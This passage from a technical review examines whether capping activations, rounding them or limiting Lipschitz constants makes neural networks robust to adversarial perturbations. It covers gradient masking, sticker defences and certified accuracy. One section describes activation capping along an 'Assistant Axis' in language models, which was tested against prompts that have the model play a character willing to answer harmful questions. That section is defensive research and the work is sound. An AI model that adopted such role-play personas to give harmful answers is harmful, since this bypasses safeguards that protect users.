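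The other sign is that accuracy remained at 8% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. With no limit on the size of the change, every image can be altered so that the network misclassifies it, so the attack must have missed such a change for each image still classified correctly. It failed on at most 0.2% of images when activations had no cap or a cap of 1. The higher accuracy at low caps is better evidence that these caps disrupt the attack's search than that they increase robustness, which is how Sooksatra and colleagues interpret it.

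A simple calculation shows how a cap of 0.01 could do this. The capped unit min(max(z, 0), 0.01) equals 0.01 × min(max(100z, 0), 1), so relative to its range it is a hundred times as steep as a unit capped at 1. Its slope is nonzero only when its input z is between 0 and 0.01. If the inputs to the 196 units were independent and standard normal, only 0.4% of inputs would be in that range. For about 46% of images, all 196 units would be flat and the gradient would be exactly zero. For most other images, the gradient would depend on only one or two units. With a cap of 1, about a third of the units would have a nonzero slope. The inputs in the trained networks may have been quite different, but the lower cap would still leave fewer units with a nonzero slope.

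#### Counting zero gradients as robustness

Sooksatra and colleagues support their results by running PGD until it reaches a point with zero gradient. They count a network as more robust if that point is close to the clean image, because an attacker can no longer use the gradient there. This measure therefore counts gradient masking as robustness. In the earlier one-unit example, the gradient is zero at the clean input itself, so the network would get the best possible score even though half the usual budget is enough to flip its decision.

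Their sensitivity maps have the same weakness. These maps multiply gradients of the scores to estimate how much each pixel matters, and a lower cap gave a lower total for a picture of a 5. Flat units would lower the total whether or not a larger change to the image could alter the decision.

Networks can also look robust to PGD when their activations are made larger instead of capped. In *Harnessing adversarial examples with a surprisingly simple defense*, Borji (2020) made the ReLUs of trained networks steeper, which enlarges their outputs. On MNIST, this worked well against PGD, and with a slope of 10 or 100, FGSM no longer reduced accuracy. Borji suspected that the gradients had become too large to be useful, and adversarial images made using a second network still reduced accuracy severely. Accuracy under PGD is therefore weak evidence that small outputs protect a network.

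#### What remains uncertain

The table does not show how much of the gain comes from masking. Robust accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy measured under any attack with the same budget, so the PGD-trained network with a cap of 0.01 has a robust accuracy of at most 89.21%. This reduces its apparent lead over the uncapped network from 8.7 points to 2.5. Both networks might do worse under a stronger attack, and either could then be more accurate than the other.

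The Carlini–Wagner results do not establish whether capping protects against small perturbations, because that attack could make changes of any size. It fooled the network on about 90% of images at a cap of 0.01, but the table does not show how many of those changes stayed within 0.1 per pixel. Some of the protection could be real, since a unit whose input is far above its cap keeps the same output under a small perturbation.

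Results for other networks are a reason for caution. One published CIFAR-10 defence that Gomes tested kept 4% accuracy against PGD with no limit on perturbation size, half what the capped network kept under the Carlini–Wagner attack. At the usual limit, the defence's accuracy was 73.5% under PGD but only 39% under AutoAttack. Sooksatra and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and nobody outside their group appears to have run it on their networks. They also report that low caps make larger networks hard to train, because the flat units block the gradients that training needs, as well as those that attacks use.

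### Masking without a cap

Recent work shows that a fair comparison also has to check the first factor in the gradient, 1 − p. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary image classifiers to tell filled bubbles on ballot papers from empty ones. For one image, a residual network gave the two classes scores of 49.2 and −48.6. The computed probability of the wrong class and the gradient were both exactly zero.

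This network's accuracy under an automatic version of PGD with the usual loss rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, although a larger budget should only help the attacker. When Mahmood and colleagues used the difference between the two scores as the loss, accuracy was 0% at every budget they tried. The networks had no defence, so masking can also appear in the uncapped networks used for comparison.

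A cap can reduce or increase this kind of masking. If the later weights stay the same, the cap makes the scores smaller, which keeps p further from 1. But training can enlarge those weights and restore the extreme scores. A comparison that uses only the ordinary loss may therefore measure how confident the two networks are rather than how robust they are.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) correct for confidence by rescaling the scores before calculating the loss, so that the gap between the two highest is always the same. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks using this method were more effective than attacks using several other losses. Rescaling keeps high confidence from shrinking the factor 1 − p towards zero, but it can't restore the gradient of the scores if flat units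 have made that gradient zero. Testing a capped network therefore also requires an attack that replaces the units' slopes or uses no gradients.

AutoAttack includes one attack that does not use gradients, Square Attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives this as a reason why gradient masking is unlikely to inflate AutoAttack results. The same reasoning applies to RCR-AF, because Yu and colleagues used AutoAttack to measure its lead over ReLU. RCR-AF also clips activations much less severely than a cap of 0.01 would, so most units with positive inputs would probably still pass on a useful gradient.

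## When does bounding layer outputs make a network robust?

Bounding a layer's outputs guarantees robustness when an attacker can change only a few of them and their combined effect is too small to overcome the classification margin. A sticker on part of an image can meet this condition, but a small change to every pixel, the usual attack in tests of capped activations, does not, because it can affect every unit at once.

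### Bounded influence

Suppose a network gives each of 100 image regions a score between −1 and 1 and adds up the scores. It answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative, so the size of the total is the margin. A sticker that touches 9 regions can change each of their scores by at most 2, and the total by at most 18. Any decision with a margin above 18 will stay the same, whatever the sticker shows. Without limits on the scores, a change to one region could reverse the decision regardless of the other 99 scores.

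A faint change to every pixel reaches all 100 regions and can move the total by up to 200. No margin can exceed 100, so the guarantee is useless against such a change. It is already useless against a change that reaches 50 regions, which can move the total by up to 100. The limit that Zantedeschi and colleagues gave for bounded ReLUs has the same weakness.

The argument holds even if the attacker can set the pixels under the sticker to any value, because it does not require a region's score to change slowly with its pixels. But the limit has to apply to the numbers that the network adds up to reach its decision. If it applies to hidden units instead, later layers can multiply those units' outputs and spread the sticker's effect to other regions. RCR-AF clips hidden units in an ordinary ResNet, so it would not have this guarantee even against stickers.

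A more exact calculation uses the scores that the sticker cannot touch. Suppose the total is 15 and the nine regions add up to −2, so the other 91 add up to 17. If the sticker pushes all nine scores down to −1, the total is still 8. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence for object detectors, uses a calculation of this kind. Repeating the calculation for every possible sticker position can certify an image, which means proving that no sticker of a given size can change the decision.

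### Defences against stickers

In an ordinary image classifier, a small sticker can affect almost every feature. Each final local feature in ResNet-50 depends on a 483 × 483-pixel square, which is larger than a typical input image. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked this network with stickers covering 3% of each ImageNet photograph, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the photographs. The stickers tended to produce extremely large local scores for the wrong class, which dominated the average.

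BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 with smaller filters, so each local score depends on a square of, for example, 17 × 17 pixels. If a sticker is p pixels wide, the regions are r pixels wide and neighbouring regions start s pixels apart, the number of regions it can reach in each direction is at most

(p + r − 1)/s, rounded up

A sticker 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. If regions are 17 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, the sticker overlaps at most 6 regions in each direction, or 36 of the image's 676 regions.

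*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) clips BagNet's local scores. Xiang and colleagues compared this defence with PatchGuard, which they also built on BagNet. Provable accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the calculation rules out a successful attack by any sticker of the given size. Unlike an estimate from attacks, it is a lower limit on robust accuracy.

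| Dataset and sticker size | Clipped BagNet, clean | Clipped BagNet, provable | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% of pixels | 49.5% | 13.4% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 49.5% | 3.1% | 54.1% | 19.7% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, 1% | 94.9% | 74.6% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, 3% | 94.9% | 45.9% | 94.8% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 84.2% | 44.2% | 84.5% | 63.8% |
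| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 84.2% | 9.3% | 83.9% | 47.3% |

PatchGuard does better, though its default settings have no upper cap. It raises negative scores to zero, finds the window of regions with the most evidence for each class, and removes that window before adding up the rest. If an attacker puts a lot of evidence for a wrong class under the sticker, PatchGuard removes the window covering it. If the attacker adds less, PatchGuard removes another window with at least as much evidence. Either way, the wrong class's total is no more than its evidence outside the sticker.

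Suppose the right class has a score of 0.6 in each of 100 regions, a wrong class has 0.4, and an attacker's sticker affects 20 regions. With scores clipped between 0 and 1, the attacker can reduce the right class's total to 80 × 0.6 = 48 and raise the wrong one's to 80 × 0.4 + 20 = 52, which changes the decision. With masking, the right class loses the 20 regions under the sticker and up to 20 more that the defence removes, which leaves it at least 60 × 0.6 = 36. The wrong class cannot exceed 80 × 0.4 = 32, so the sticker cannot change the decision.

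Voting is another way to bound influence. De-randomized Smoothing, a defence in the same comparison, classifies narrow bands of the image separately and gives each band one vote. On CIFAR-10, a sticker 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 bands of width 4. Each changed vote can narrow the lead by at most two, so the sticker cannot overturn a lead of more than 16 votes. The defence's provable accuracy at this sticker size (2.4% of the pixels) was 56.2%, about six times that of Clipped BagNet.

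A new attack can lower a provable accuracy only by breaking the assumptions behind it, for example with a larger sticker or several stickers. According to *DetectorGuard*, PatchGuard's masking offers only limited robustness against several stickers. Clipping, which *DetectorGuard* combines with BagNet, extends to them more easily because the numbers of affected regions add up. A later defence, PatchCleanser (2022), certifies any image classifier, so it does not need BagNet's small regions.

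### Clipping the length of feature vectors

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, made ordinary classifiers more resistant to stickers without a certificate. (This is a different group from the one behind RCR-AF.) At each location in an image, a layer produces a vector of features. A universal patch, which is a sticker that works on many images and in many positions, tends to make the vectors near it unusually long. The defence shortens any vector f whose length exceeds α times the average length at that layer:

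new length = min( length of f, α × average length over all locations )

The vector's direction stays the same. The researchers inserted this step after each module of a trained network and used values of α close to 1. They generated the stickers against the defended network, so the attack accounted for the clipping.

An undefended ResNet-50 classified 0.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly when stickers covered 5% of each image. Clipping at α = 1.1 raised this to about 59.5% under both attacks tested and lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 73.3%. On CIFAR-10, clipping raised accuracy under the two attacks from about 28% to 55%, and to about 68% when combined with a form of adversarial training.

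The defence was weaker against other stickers. In tests at α = 1.0, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.4% when the sticker was four times as wide as it was high, and to 50.6% when the attacker designed a separate sticker for each image.

A relative cap does not bound the attacker's influence, because the attacker can raise the average. Suppose 48 of 49 vectors have length 1 and the sticker gives the last one length 1,000. The average is then about 21, so at α = 1 the last vector is clipped to length 21, while the others have a combined length of 48. If the sticker can produce a length of 10,000, the clipped vector has length 205, which is more than the others combined. Clipping at many layers makes such lengths harder to reach but does not rule them out. In a ResNet, the sticker can also affect features far from its position.

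### Rounding activations

Activation quantisation bounds each activation and rounds it to one of a few levels, usually to save memory and computation. With n bits, there are 2ⁿ levels. Rounding removes any change too small to move an activation to another level, so it could in principle stop a faint perturbation that reaches every unit.

Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, used tanh to squeeze activations between −1 and 1, then rounded them to fixed levels, which with two bits are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. In a second version, training also adjusted the thresholds between levels. They combined both versions with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the two-bit network with adjustable thresholds was 79.83% accurate under PGD, compared with 48.70% for an ordinary ReLU network.

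The paper's results showed two signs of gradient masking. The network was less accurate under one-step FGSM (76.37%) than under PGD, and less accurate still (60.46%) on adversarial images made with a separate network. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradients can easily mislead an attack.

*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) repeated the experiment and added a network with ReLUs capped at 6. All three networks had adversarial training.

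| Activations | Clean | PGD on the network itself | PGD images from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| Tanh, two bits | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| ReLU capped at 6, two bits | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh network was the most accurate when PGD used the attacked network's gradients, but it was less accurate than the full-precision network on adversarial images generated without access to its gradients. It was also the only network that lost more accuracy to the second attack than to the first. Lin and colleagues concluded that its apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The network with capped ReLUs showed no sign of masking and was slightly less robust than the full-precision one, so combining bounding and rounding did not improve robustness.

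#### How rounding enlarges a perturbation

Rounding can also enlarge a change. A ReLU capped at 6 and rounded to three bits has eight levels about 0.86 apart, and inputs below about 0.43 round to 0. A change from 0.30 to 0.40 therefore disappears, but a change from 0.42 to 0.44 becomes a jump from 0 to 0.86, about 43 times as large. Bounding the output does not prevent this, because the jump stays within the range.

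Lin and colleagues measured this effect after the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Three-bit rounding reduced the relative difference between clean and perturbed activations when the attacker's budget was small, but increased it when the budget exceeded about 3/255. Perturbations usually grow as they pass through a network, so even a small one can become large enough for rounding to amplify it further.

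Their remedy was to limit this growth with a penalty on each layer's weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The penalty is zero when the matrix preserves the length of every vector, so the layer does not enlarge perturbations. A larger β enforces this more strongly. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at a budget of 8/255, without adversarial training.

| Activations | No penalty, clean | No penalty, FGSM | β = 0.001, clean | β = 0.001, FGSM |
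|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| Five bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| Three bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| One bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Five-bit rounding without the penalty hardly affected clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by nine points. When the penalty was applied, rounding raised accuracy under attack by as much as 2.7 points. The penalty alone raised the full-precision network's accuracy under attack by almost ten points, so most of the improvement came from controlling sensitivity.

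FGSM makes the benefit look larger than it is. Under PGD at the same budget, a one-bit network with a stronger penalty (β = 0.002) and no adversarial training reached 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for an ordinary network. On PGD images generated using another network, it reached 50%, compared with 64% for the ordinary network. Combined with PGD training, the method raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%. Lin and colleagues ran these tests before AutoAttack was released.

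Lin and colleagues also found a practical example of the rescaling problem described earlier. A network with ReLUs capped at 1 can compute the same functions as one with a cap of 6 if the surrounding weights change by a factor of six. With ordinary four-bit rounding, however, clean accuracy was 93.49% for the lower cap and 94.41% for the higher one. They attribute this difference to the lower cap making training harder, and adding the penalty removed the difference.

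### Rescaling channels

A recent relative of these methods bounds the factor that multiplies an activation. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a small module called A3 near the end of a network. For each image, a learned mask selects some of the channels, which are groups of activations that come from the same filter. If s₁ is the total size of all the activations and s₂ the total size of the selected ones, the module computes

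q = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

It multiplies the selected channels by 1 − q and the others by q. For example, if s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 100, q is about 0.67, so the selected channels shrink to about a third of their size and the others to about two thirds. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, but the outputs have no fixed cap, so the bounded-influence guarantee does not apply.

During training, the module also produces an amplified version of the activations. An extra loss term rewards the network for doing better on perturbed images with attenuated activations than on clean images with amplified ones. Tests use only the attenuated version. The table shows results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including a test in which the researchers switched off the rescaling after training.

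| Network | Clean | Twenty-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, rescaling off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, rescaling on | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

A3 improved accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but by only 3 under AutoAttack. Rescaling the activations at test time added 7.1 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the AutoAttack gain, 2.4 points, remained without rescaling, so it came from A3's effect on training.

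Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking. More PGD steps and larger budgets lowered accuracy, and AutoAttack's gradient-free attack was weaker than its other three, as expected if gradients aren't masked. But the gap between PGD and AutoAttack grew from about 5 points to 11 with the rescaling, which suggests that PGD misses many harmful perturbations of the rescaled network.

### Capping one direction in a language model

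Researchers have also bounded activations in language models to keep the models from slipping into harmful roles. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three models as the models answered questions normally and as characters such as a ghost or a bard. They subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for normal answers to get a direction in activation space, which they called the Assistant Axis.

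Their method, activation capping, sets a lower limit on how far the activations point along this axis. If h is the vector of activations at one layer, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the limit, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along the axis. With τ = 10, a component of 6 rises to 10 and a component of 12 doesn't change. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the components they had recorded, which was close to the average for normal answers. They applied the limit at every token (a word or part of a word) in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

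They tested the method on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt that told the model to play a character willing to answer it. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the limit using these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. In separate trial conversations, the limit also stopped the models from encouraging a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts.

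Lu and colleagues changed models that were already trained and counted harmful responses. They did not use Rademacher complexity, which helps bound the generalisation gap. Their method only sets a lower limit on activations along the axis, and a prompt can still change the activations in every other direction, so the evidence that the method works is purely experimental.

The right limit also depends on the language of the conversation. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured where Qwen's normal answers lie along the English axis in 31 languages. Only the English average was above the limit that Lu and colleagues had set using English text. The limit would therefore alter typical activations during normal answers in the other 30 languages, generally most in those with the least text on the web.

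## When does bounding the Lipschitz constant make a network robust?

A bound on the Lipschitz constant makes a network robust when the network's margins are large compared with the bound. For each input, one can then prove that no change below a certain size alters the decision. For the best networks of 2026, such proofs cover more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.42. The proofs are much weaker against ℓ∞ changes, and a loose bound can make them useless.

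### The margin certificate

The protected radius from earlier, m/K, uses the Lipschitz constant K of the margin. Designers usually control a different constant, L, which limits how fast the vector of all the scores, F(x), can change in the ℓ2 norm. The lead of the top class y over another class j, F_y − F_j, is the dot product of F with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so each lead, and therefore the margin, has Lipschitz constant at most √2 · L. If y leads the runner-up by m, no change of ℓ2 length below

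m / (√2 · L)

can alter the decision.

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the score of y falls by as much as the score of j rises. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes how the result also holds for other norms. For ℓ∞, with L measured in that norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2.

The protected radius depends on the ratio of the margin m to the Lipschitz constant L. With m = 3 and L = 10, the radius is 0.21. If a restriction halves L and the margin falls to 2, the radius grows to 0.28. If the margin instead falls to 1, the radius shrinks to 0.14 despite the smaller L.

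*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers at a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100 or so. The other network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Its margin is thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, yet its nearest misclassified input is more than three times as far away.

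A certificate proves that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, as is the provable accuracy of the defences against stickers, while the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper limit.

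### Limiting each layer

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is intractable, so designers use an upper limit, the product of the layers' operator norms, which also appears in the spectral bound. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and its operator norm is the largest of them.

Several methods keep that largest value down. The table shows what three of them do to a matrix with singular values 4, 1 and 0.5 when the limit is 1.

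| Method | Effect on the singular values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Divides them all by the largest | 1, 0.25, 0.125 |
| Spectral clipping | Lowers only those above the limit | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Orthogonal layer | Makes them all 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Most methods find the largest singular value by power iteration. They repeatedly multiply a random vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. The weights change little between training steps, so one round per step is usually enough to keep the estimate up to date.

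Spectral normalisation also weakens directions that were not too strong. In the doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) avoids this with a fast form of spectral clipping that removes only the excess in the strongest direction, then repeats this for the next strongest. In ResNet-18 networks without batch normalisation, the clipped version reached 92.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 88.8% for an earlier method that divides the whole matrix.

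Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every vector. *LipSSD* (2026) uses them in an object detector because small singular values would weaken the gradients that training needs. Lin and colleagues added a penalty for departures from orthogonality when training their rounded networks, but a penalty makes the weight matrix only approximately orthogonal. A stricter method trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weight matrix, which is orthogonal for any θ. A third option is to change the training algorithm so that every update keeps the weight matrix orthogonal.

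Orthogonality may not always be worth having. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of limiting the weights of small CIFAR-10 networks. Only spectral normalisation and two forms of spectral clipping came within one percentage point of the baseline's accuracy. Pushing all the singular values towards 1, as orthogonality requires, did somewhat worse.

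Randomised smoothing limits the Lipschitz constant without changing the weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, and the network's prediction for each copy counts as a vote. If p is the share of votes for a class and Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve, then Ψ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ as a function of the image, however large the network's own constant is. With σ = 0.5 and votes of 90% against 10%, the certified radius is 0.64. The guarantee holds only with high probability because the vote shares are estimates. Smoothing also takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, according to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whereas a network with a known L needs one.

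### Training for a large margin

A network with L = 1 and ordinary training can have correct certificates that are all close to zero. The training loss therefore has to reward margins. The simplest version charges the network

max(√2 · L · ε − m, 0)

for each training image, where m is the margin of the correct class. The charge disappears once the certificate reaches the target radius ε.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced GloRo in 2021. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the network gets an extra class that means "not certified", with a score equal to the runner-up's plus √2 · L · ε. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3 and ε is 0.5. With L = 1, the extra class scores 3.7, so the top class still wins and the image is certified. With L = 4, the extra class scores 5.8 and wins, so the image is not certified. Training with the usual loss then pushes the network towards a larger gap between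 the top two scores or a smaller L, whichever is easier to achieve.

Later losses apply the margin more selectively. EMMA, from 2023, applies the full radius only against the class that is currently the closest competitor. The BRONet loss, from 2025, gives less weight to images whose margins already exceed the target, which frees capacity for the rest.

### Adding a limit to adversarial training

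Researchers can also use these limits to regularise adversarial training, without computing certificates. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 against three attacks. The first two could move each image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 5% of the images' average ℓ2 norm. One did so in a single step, and the other, a form of PGD, took 15. The third had no fixed limit but was penalised for larger changes. Spectral normalisation raised test accuracy under these attacks by 9, 11 and 4 percentage points respectively.

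They repeated the comparison for 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, and accuracy improved in almost all of them. The limit on its own also made AlexNet more robust, but less than adversarial training did. Two features of the design probably exaggerate the benefit. The main comparison networks had no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation, so some of the gain may be no more than any method of reducing overfitting would have produced. The attacks also predate AutoAttack.

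In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) added two penalties to the loss, one on the average slope and one on the largest slope, which is the Lipschitz constant. They proved that networks trained with the penalty on the largest slope converge to a limit as the amount of data grows. The rate of convergence does not depend on depth, but it gets very slow for high-dimensional inputs. To defend against adversarial attacks, they concentrated on the average slope, and showed that penalising it amounts to one-step adversarial training.

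Such a penalty gives no certificate of robustness, because training can measure slopes only at particular images. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest slope found there may grossly underestimate the true Lipschitz constant.

### The best certified accuracies

LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, has the best results so far among networks with a built-in limit on their Lipschitz constant. It uses orthogonal matrices throughout, and its training algorithm updates them directly. It mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels sideways, up or down, instead of using ordinary convolutions. It does this because Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution that treats each channel separately preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign.

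The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii for LipNeXt and some predecessors. The Cayley network uses orthogonal layers, and AOL uses nearly orthogonal ones. "Generated images" means the training set also contained pictures from a diffusion model.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
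| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

AOL is an exception to the steady progress. It has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, but without generated images it beats even LipNeXt at the largest radius. All these networks have the same Lipschitz constant or can easily be rescaled to it, so the differences come from their margins. AOL classifies fewer images correctly, but with larger margins.

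Progress on ImageNet came later. A LipNeXt network with two billion parameters classifies 57.0% of clean images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius, up from 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison.

### Certified networks and adversarial training

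Neither Hu and colleagues nor Brau and colleagues report the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks at the same ℓ2 radii for comparison. Even with those figures, the comparison would be uneven, because certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. A network with a certified accuracy of 55.8% may withstand attacks on many more images, since the certificate also fails when the bound is too loose. Running AutoAttack on LipNeXt would show how much of any shortfall against adversarially trained networks comes from the loose bound rather than the network itself.

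The RobustBench figures for adversarial training do not fill the gap, because they concern ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. An ℓ2 certificate covers only small ℓ∞ changes. If each of d input values changes by a, the ℓ2 length of the change is a√d, so a radius of r covers only ℓ∞ changes below r/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so a radius of 108/255 covers ℓ∞ changes of just under 2/255, and covering 8/255 would take a radius of about 443/255. The covered change gets smaller as resolution increases. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 1 does not cover even an ℓ∞ change of 1/255. Designers who want ℓ∞ certificates can bound the Lipschitz constant in that norm directly, by limiting the sum of the absolute weights coming into each unit in every layer.

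### Loose bounds

The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has operator norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 but the bound is about a million, so the certificates are about a million times too small. Finlay and colleagues note that the gap can grow exponentially with depth, partly because the product doesn't account for the activation functions.

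Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they scale every direction equally. If a network is trained without limiting its layers' Lipschitz constants, their product is usually too large to be a useful bound.

The trade-off between a small bound and accuracy can be severe in transformers, the networks behind language models. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so the slope grows without limit as the input grows. Newhouse and colleagues replaced these parts with bounded versions and limited all the weights. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, a transformer with 145 million parameters predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for an unrestricted one. A version that matched the unrestricted network's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

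They suspect that the true constant is far lower, because the largest activation they saw in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. This is weak evidence at best, since small activations do not rule out steep slopes. Confusing size with sensitivity also undermines the RCR-AF proof.

Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness only on two simple CIFAR-10 networks, not on their transformers. Both networks had about 45% clean accuracy, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other a bound of 7,618.8. Under ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly as the allowed perturbation grew. The networks were also trained with different algorithms, so the smaller bound may not be the only reason for the difference.

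### Batch normalisation

Limiting the weight matrices has little effect if batch normalisation restores the lost scale. In a small MNIST network, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that the operator norm of the batch normalisation layer rose as the clipping limit on the convolution fell.

The thesis reports several ways of handling this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with all convolutions and dense layers clipped to 1. The attacks were 50-step PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

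| Network | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Clipped, batch normalisation untouched | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Clipped, batch normalisation clipped separately | 90.6% | 26.0% | 41.5% |
| Clipped, each convolution clipped jointly with its batch normalisation | 94.6% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Clipped, batch normalisation removed | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |

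Removing batch normalisation was the only change that greatly improved accuracy under PGD, but it lowered clean accuracy by almost three points. Joint clipping preserved clean accuracy and helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but under PGD it was hardly better than ignoring the problem. One reason may be that the combined layers were still approaching their limit of 1 when training ended.

The table includes no network with neither clipping nor batch normalisation, so it does not separate their effects. Another experiment in the thesis helps separate them, because among networks without batch normalisation, robustness rose as the clipping limit fell. The attacks were also mild, since an ordinary network would have lost nearly all its accuracy at the usual budget. None of these networks has a robustness certificate.

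DLA, a deeper network in the same study, could not learn without batch normalisation. Joint clipping raised its accuracy under PGD from 21.7% to 25.9%.

The thesis also tested ensembles, in which several networks decide together. Networks with lower Lipschitz constants were individually harder to fool, but an attack that fooled one was more likely to fool the others. Clipping still raised the accuracy of a three-network ensemble from 30.3% to 35.2% on images perturbed using separate networks. Forcing the members to respond to different directions added another percentage point.

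### What norm-limited ReLU networks cannot compute

A strict limit on every layer's Lipschitz constant also restricts what a ReLU network can compute. For example, a network with one hidden layer and a limit of 1 on each layer can't represent |x|, even though |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. Let u be the list of weights into the hidden units and v the list of weights out of them, each of length at most 1. For large positive x, only units with positive incoming weights are active, and for large negative x, only those with negative incoming weights are. No unit is in both groups, so the sizes of the slopes on the two sides add up to at most 1. The absolute value needs a slope of size 1 on each side, so the largest multiple of |x| such a network can represent is |x|/2.

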